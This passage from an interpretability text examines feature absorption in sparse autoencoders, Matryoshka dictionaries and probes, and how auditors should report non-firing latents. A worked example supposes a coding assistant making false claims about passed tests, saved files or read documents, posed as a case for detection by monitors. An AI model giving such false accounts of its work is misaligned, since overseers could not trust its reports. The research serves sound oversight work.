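The test can exclude doubtful cases by setting a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, a minimum share of the direction, and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published values disable all three limits. A latent therefore counts if its contribution is at all positive, even when its overlap with the probe is accidental, and accidental negative contributions do not cancel it out. This could raise the score where there is no absorption. The effect is probably small, at least in sparse dictionaries, because some designs have scores close to zero. Unlike ablation, the test also provides no causal evidence.

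### Searching for the absorbing latents

Listing the decoder directions most similar to the probe is a poor way to find absorbing latents, because it mostly returns the general latent and its splits. Most absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found have a cosine similarity of 0.15 or less with the probe, so a cut-off of 0.3 would miss them.

Lowering the cosine cut-off to 0.05 brings in too many unrelated latents. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions have a cosine above 0.05 about 0.8% of the time, which gives about 130 unrelated latents per letter in a dictionary of 16,000. Real decoder directions are not random, so the true number will differ, but it would still be large.

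The search is much easier once a missed input is known, because only the latents that fire on that input can have replaced the general one. In the dictionary that contains latent 6510, about 59 latents fire on an average token, and fewer than one of them would be expected to have a cosine above 0.05 by chance. Ranking these latents by contribution, which is activation times cosine, also finds latents like 1085 that have a low cosine but fire strongly.

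The weights can give evidence of absorption even when no missed inputs have been found. In the two-concept model, the encoder directions of the general and specific latents are f1 − δf2 and f2, so their dot product is −δ. The decoder directions are f1 and f2 + δf1, with a dot product of +δ. Without absorption, both products are zero. One could therefore search a dictionary for pairs of latents whose dot product is negative in the encoder and positive in the decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this kind of asymmetry to detect absorption, and even to recover hierarchies of concepts, but warn that it can have other causes. In a real dictionary the decoder overlaps are also as small as the cosines above, so a search over all pairs would return many that match by chance.

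### Repairs that keep the dictionary

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold, which recovers partially absorbed cases but causes more off-topic firings and does nothing for complete absorption. Checking the latent's value before the function σ sets it to zero does not help with complete absorption either. In the two-concept model, this value is 1 − δ on the child's inputs, so at δ = 1 it is zero, the same as on an input that contains neither concept.

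Another option is to group the general latent with the latents that absorb it and flag a text when any of them fires. For "starts with S", the group would contain latents 6510 and 1085 and the latents for any other absorbed words. Like a sparse probe, the group still misses absorbed subtypes that nobody has seen. It may also have to be very large, since almost any common word could have its own absorbing latent.

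Each added latent also produces its own false alarms. Suppose a group for a concept includes 20 specific latents, each of which fires wrongly on 0.1% of texts, with no overlap between them. Together they raise false alarms on 2% of texts. If 1% of texts contain the concept and the group catches all of them, only one alarm in three is correct. Latents for single words are precise enough to avoid this problem, but a latent for forged invoices might well fire on news reports about invoice fraud.

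#### Reading along the decoder direction

The reconstruction still contains an absorbed concept, so one can ignore which latent supplied it and measure how far the rebuilt vector extends along the general latent's decoder direction. In the two-concept model, this direction is f1. On an input with both concepts, the general latent contributes 1 − δ and the specific latent contributes δ:

â·f1 = (1 − δ) + δ = 1

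The result is also 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when neither concept is present. The readout is therefore correct for every amount of absorption and doesn't require a list of absorbing latents. On "short", latent 1085 supplies about as much of the letter's direction as 6510 usually does, so a readout along that direction should detect the word.

The example works so well because its directions are perpendicular. In a real model, directions overlap, and every active latent adds its activation times its cosine with the chosen direction to the readout. Suppose another concept, g, has a cosine of 0.3 with f1. A text that contains g at strength 4 but not the parent gives a readout of 1.2, which looks like a clear detection. Many small overlaps can also cause errors. If 40 unrelated latents fire at strength 1 and their cosines are random, the readout varies by about 0.13 around its correct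 value. At strength 5, it varies by about 0.66, which is too much to separate 0 from 1 reliably.

The general latent's encoder can avoid these errors by subtracting overlapping concepts. With weights f1 − 0.3g, its response to g is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and its response to f1 is still 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. But the same kind of subtraction causes absorption when the encoder subtracts the child. Reading along the decoder direction discards both the useful and the harmful subtractions.

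The readout is close to a dense linear probe. Because the reconstruction approximates the activation vector, one could skip the reconstruction and take the dot product of f1 with the activation itself, which amounts to a dense probe with weights taken from the dictionary. This also keeps whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A trained probe can learn to subtract g without subtracting the child, provided its training texts include both. The readout is therefore most useful to someone with no labelled examples, who can use it to find candidate misses and then read them. Choosing a sensible threshold still takes some texts with known answers.

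#### Solving for the activations again

An SAE's encoder computes all the activations in a single step, so they can be inaccurate even when the decoder directions are good. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs* on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active concepts. They kept each trained decoder and, for each input, solved for the sparse combination of its directions that best reconstructed the input. With 3,072 equally common concepts and a ReLU dictionary of the same width, this raised the correlation between the latents' activations and the concepts' true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, the dictionary had learned the directions badly, and the same method raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17.

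This could recover misses caused by a poor encoder, but not those caused by absorption. At complete absorption, the two decoder directions are f1 and f1 + f2. The only way to produce f1 + f2 is to use the second direction alone, so an exact solution also leaves the general latent at zero. The concepts in this experiment occurred independently, so its gains are not evidence that the method helps with hierarchical concepts.

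Choi and colleagues also propose training dictionaries without an encoder, solving for the activations at every step. This might help a little, since they cite 2026 research linking single-step encoders to absorption. But Dorrell's argument that an optimal sparse dictionary has no latent that fires only alongside another does not depend on an encoder. The method also penalises similar decoder directions among latents that fire together, but this penalty does not affect completely absorbed pairs, because they never fire together.

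#### Adding a dense probe

A dense probe run alongside the latent can catch cases the latent misses, whatever the cause, and a disagreement between the two may indicate a miss. The probe needs labelled data, including examples of the subtypes that matter. Once the labels exist, the probe is usually the better detector, so an auditor could use latents to suggest subtypes and the probe to detect them.

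### Dictionaries that absorb less

All of these repairs deal with absorption after training. The best-known attempt to prevent it is the Matryoshka dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction loss was the sum of five errors, one each for reconstructing the activations from only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all of them.

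In the two-concept model, suppose the general latent belongs to the first group and the specific latent to a later one. On an input with both concepts, the small reconstruction has only the general latent to work with and produces (1 − δ)f1. Its squared error is

‖f1 + f2 − (1 − δ)f1‖² = 1 + δ²

The 1 is unavoidable because the first group has no latent for the child. The δ² is the error that absorption adds, which an ordinary dictionary's loss does not include. Absorption also lowers the sparsity penalty by λδ. If the loss counts that penalty once, the best value of δ is λ/2 instead of 1. With λ = 0.1, the general latent would fire at 0.95 on the child's inputs, whereas with ordinary training it would not fire on them at all.

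Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial activations with a tree of concepts. The parent latents of an ordinary dictionary went silent whenever a child concept was present, while those of the Matryoshka dictionary kept firing. They then trained ordinary dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fired on female words, including names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent was silent on "Lily", and a latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had a specific latent for each name and a general latent that also fired on both.

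The "Lily" example suggests that absorption also affects concepts other than spelling. The evidence is weaker than for "short" because it comes from matching activation patterns, not ablations, but the comparison between two sizes makes absorption the natural explanation.

The main test compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B using SAEBench. The table shows the results at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Batch TopK | Matryoshka |
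|---|---|---|
| Absorption on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka dictionary reduced absorption about tenfold, but its reconstruction was slightly worse, and training with five nested reconstructions took about 50% longer. An absorption score of 0.49 does not necessarily mean that the latents miss 49% of the tokens, because SAEBench's score also rises when they fire weakly.

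Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as dictionaries got wider in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. These did best in the usual range of L0, but were often no better than the others when L0 was above 200.

Less absorption should make single latents better classifiers. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on SAEBench's 35 sparse probing tasks, choosing one latent per task. Matryoshka dictionaries beat batch TopK dictionaries at every L0 and beat all other designs at lower L0s. But Karvonen and colleagues report that all designs score within a narrow range on these tasks, and that the best scores came from plain ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200, which do worse on absorption. If absorption were the main reason single latents classify poorly, a tenfold reduction in absorption should have produced a larger gain. Perhaps few of the 35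 tasks depend on absorbed subtypes, or perhaps other causes of misses matter more. Matryoshka latents also did clearly worse than linear probes in *SynthSAEBench*.

#### What nested training does not protect

The extra error δ² arises only if some reconstruction includes the general latent without the specific one. If both latents are in the same group, or the specific latent is in an earlier group, no such reconstruction exists, and absorption saves as much as before.

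A score of 0.05 on first letters may be optimistic for the rare concepts that interest auditors most. The first group has to reconstruct all activations with 2,048 latents, so it will mostly contain latents for very common concepts, such as first letters. A latent for deception would more likely end up in a later group, together with many narrow latents. The last group alone contains 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the group sizes at random for every training batch, which would sometimes put a boundary between any two given latents. The fixed sizes did slightly better on their evaluations, but those evaluations did not include rare concepts of this kind.

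The latents are ordered in groups, and a general latent in an early group can be absorbed only by latents in the same group or an earlier one, so there are far fewer latents to check than the whole dictionary contains.

Nested training also encourages the feature hedging described earlier. While the first group has a latent for the parent and none for the child, it can reduce its error by adding a little of the child to the parent's latent. Suppose the latent writes f1 + c·f2 and always fires at 1. Its squared error is c² when the parent occurs alone and (1 − c)² when both concepts occur. With the toy frequencies of 0.20 for the parent alone and 0.05 for both, the average error is smallest at c = 0.2. Including the full reconstruction's error lowers the best c, because the full reconstruction can add the missing part when the child is present but still contains the unwanted f2 when the parent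 occurs alone. If both errors count equally and the sparsity penalty is ignored, the best value is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11.

A hedged latent is a slightly impure version of the parent, so it might fire on texts that merely resemble the child, and turning it up or down would also change the child a little. For a detector that must not miss cases, hedging is preferable to absorption because false alarms are visible, unlike silent misses.

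#### Freezing the general latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that latents in Matryoshka dictionaries can still be redundant, combine several concepts, or differ between training runs. They trained Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in seven cycles. After each cycle, they ranked the latents in the smallest reconstruction by their influence on the model's next-token predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total influence. They froze the encoder directions of these latents for the next cycle and trained everything else from scratch. The final set contained the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. New dictionaries built around these latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on several SAEBench measures.

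In the main version, the limit on active latents does not apply to the core, so silencing a core latent does not make room for another. The core's encoder directions are also frozen, so they cannot acquire the negative component that stops a general latent from firing on a child concept. By the reasoning of the two-concept model, the core should therefore resist further absorption, but any exceptions already in a direction when it was copied would remain. The selection favours latents that help predict ordinary text, so a latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour has little chance of being among the 197.

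### What to report when a latent does not fire

Readers can draw conclusions from a report that a latent did not fire only if they know how the auditor measured it. The report should give the dictionary's width and L0, the layer, the tokens examined, how the auditor combined activations across tokens, and the threshold. It should also give the highest activation in the whole set of texts. If that value is exactly zero, the finding holds for any positive threshold, but if it is just below the threshold, the finding depends on an arbitrary choice.

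The second requirement is positive controls, which are texts known to contain the concept and run through exactly the same procedure. They should resemble the texts under audit in language, length and format, and should cover as many subtypes as possible. Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 transcripts of a coding assistant for false claims about completed work, and a latent with a suitable label does not activate on any of them. The auditor also has 60 positive controls for each of three subtypes, and a dense probe trained on other examples.

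| False claim | Controls | Latent fires | Probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 60 | 59 | 58 |
| File saved | 60 | 57 | 58 |
| Document read | 60 | 0 | 55 |
| Total | 180 | 116 | 171 |

The latent's overall recall is 0.64, which doesn't reflect its recall on any of the three subtypes. When it doesn't fire, that is good evidence against the first two kinds of false claim but no evidence against the third. The probe's results show that the activations do represent the third kind, so the auditor can run the diagnosis on those 60 controls and look for an absorbing latent.

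The report should also include the probe's results on the audited texts. If the probe flags 30 of the 2,000 transcripts and a reviewer finds four false claims among them, all about documents, the latent missed at least four cases. If the probe flags none, the conclusion that the latent missed nothing is stronger, but only for the subtypes on which the probe has worked.

Sometimes an auditor has no positive controls because nobody has examples of the behaviour in question. The auditor can then report that the latent did not fire and that its recall is unknown. A related control, such as a transcript in which the model admits to a false claim, may still help, but it tests only whether the latent responds to the topic. When a latent does not fire, the report should state what was not tested, for example: "The latent did not fire on these transcripts. We have not tested whether it fires when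 this model makes a false claim about a document."
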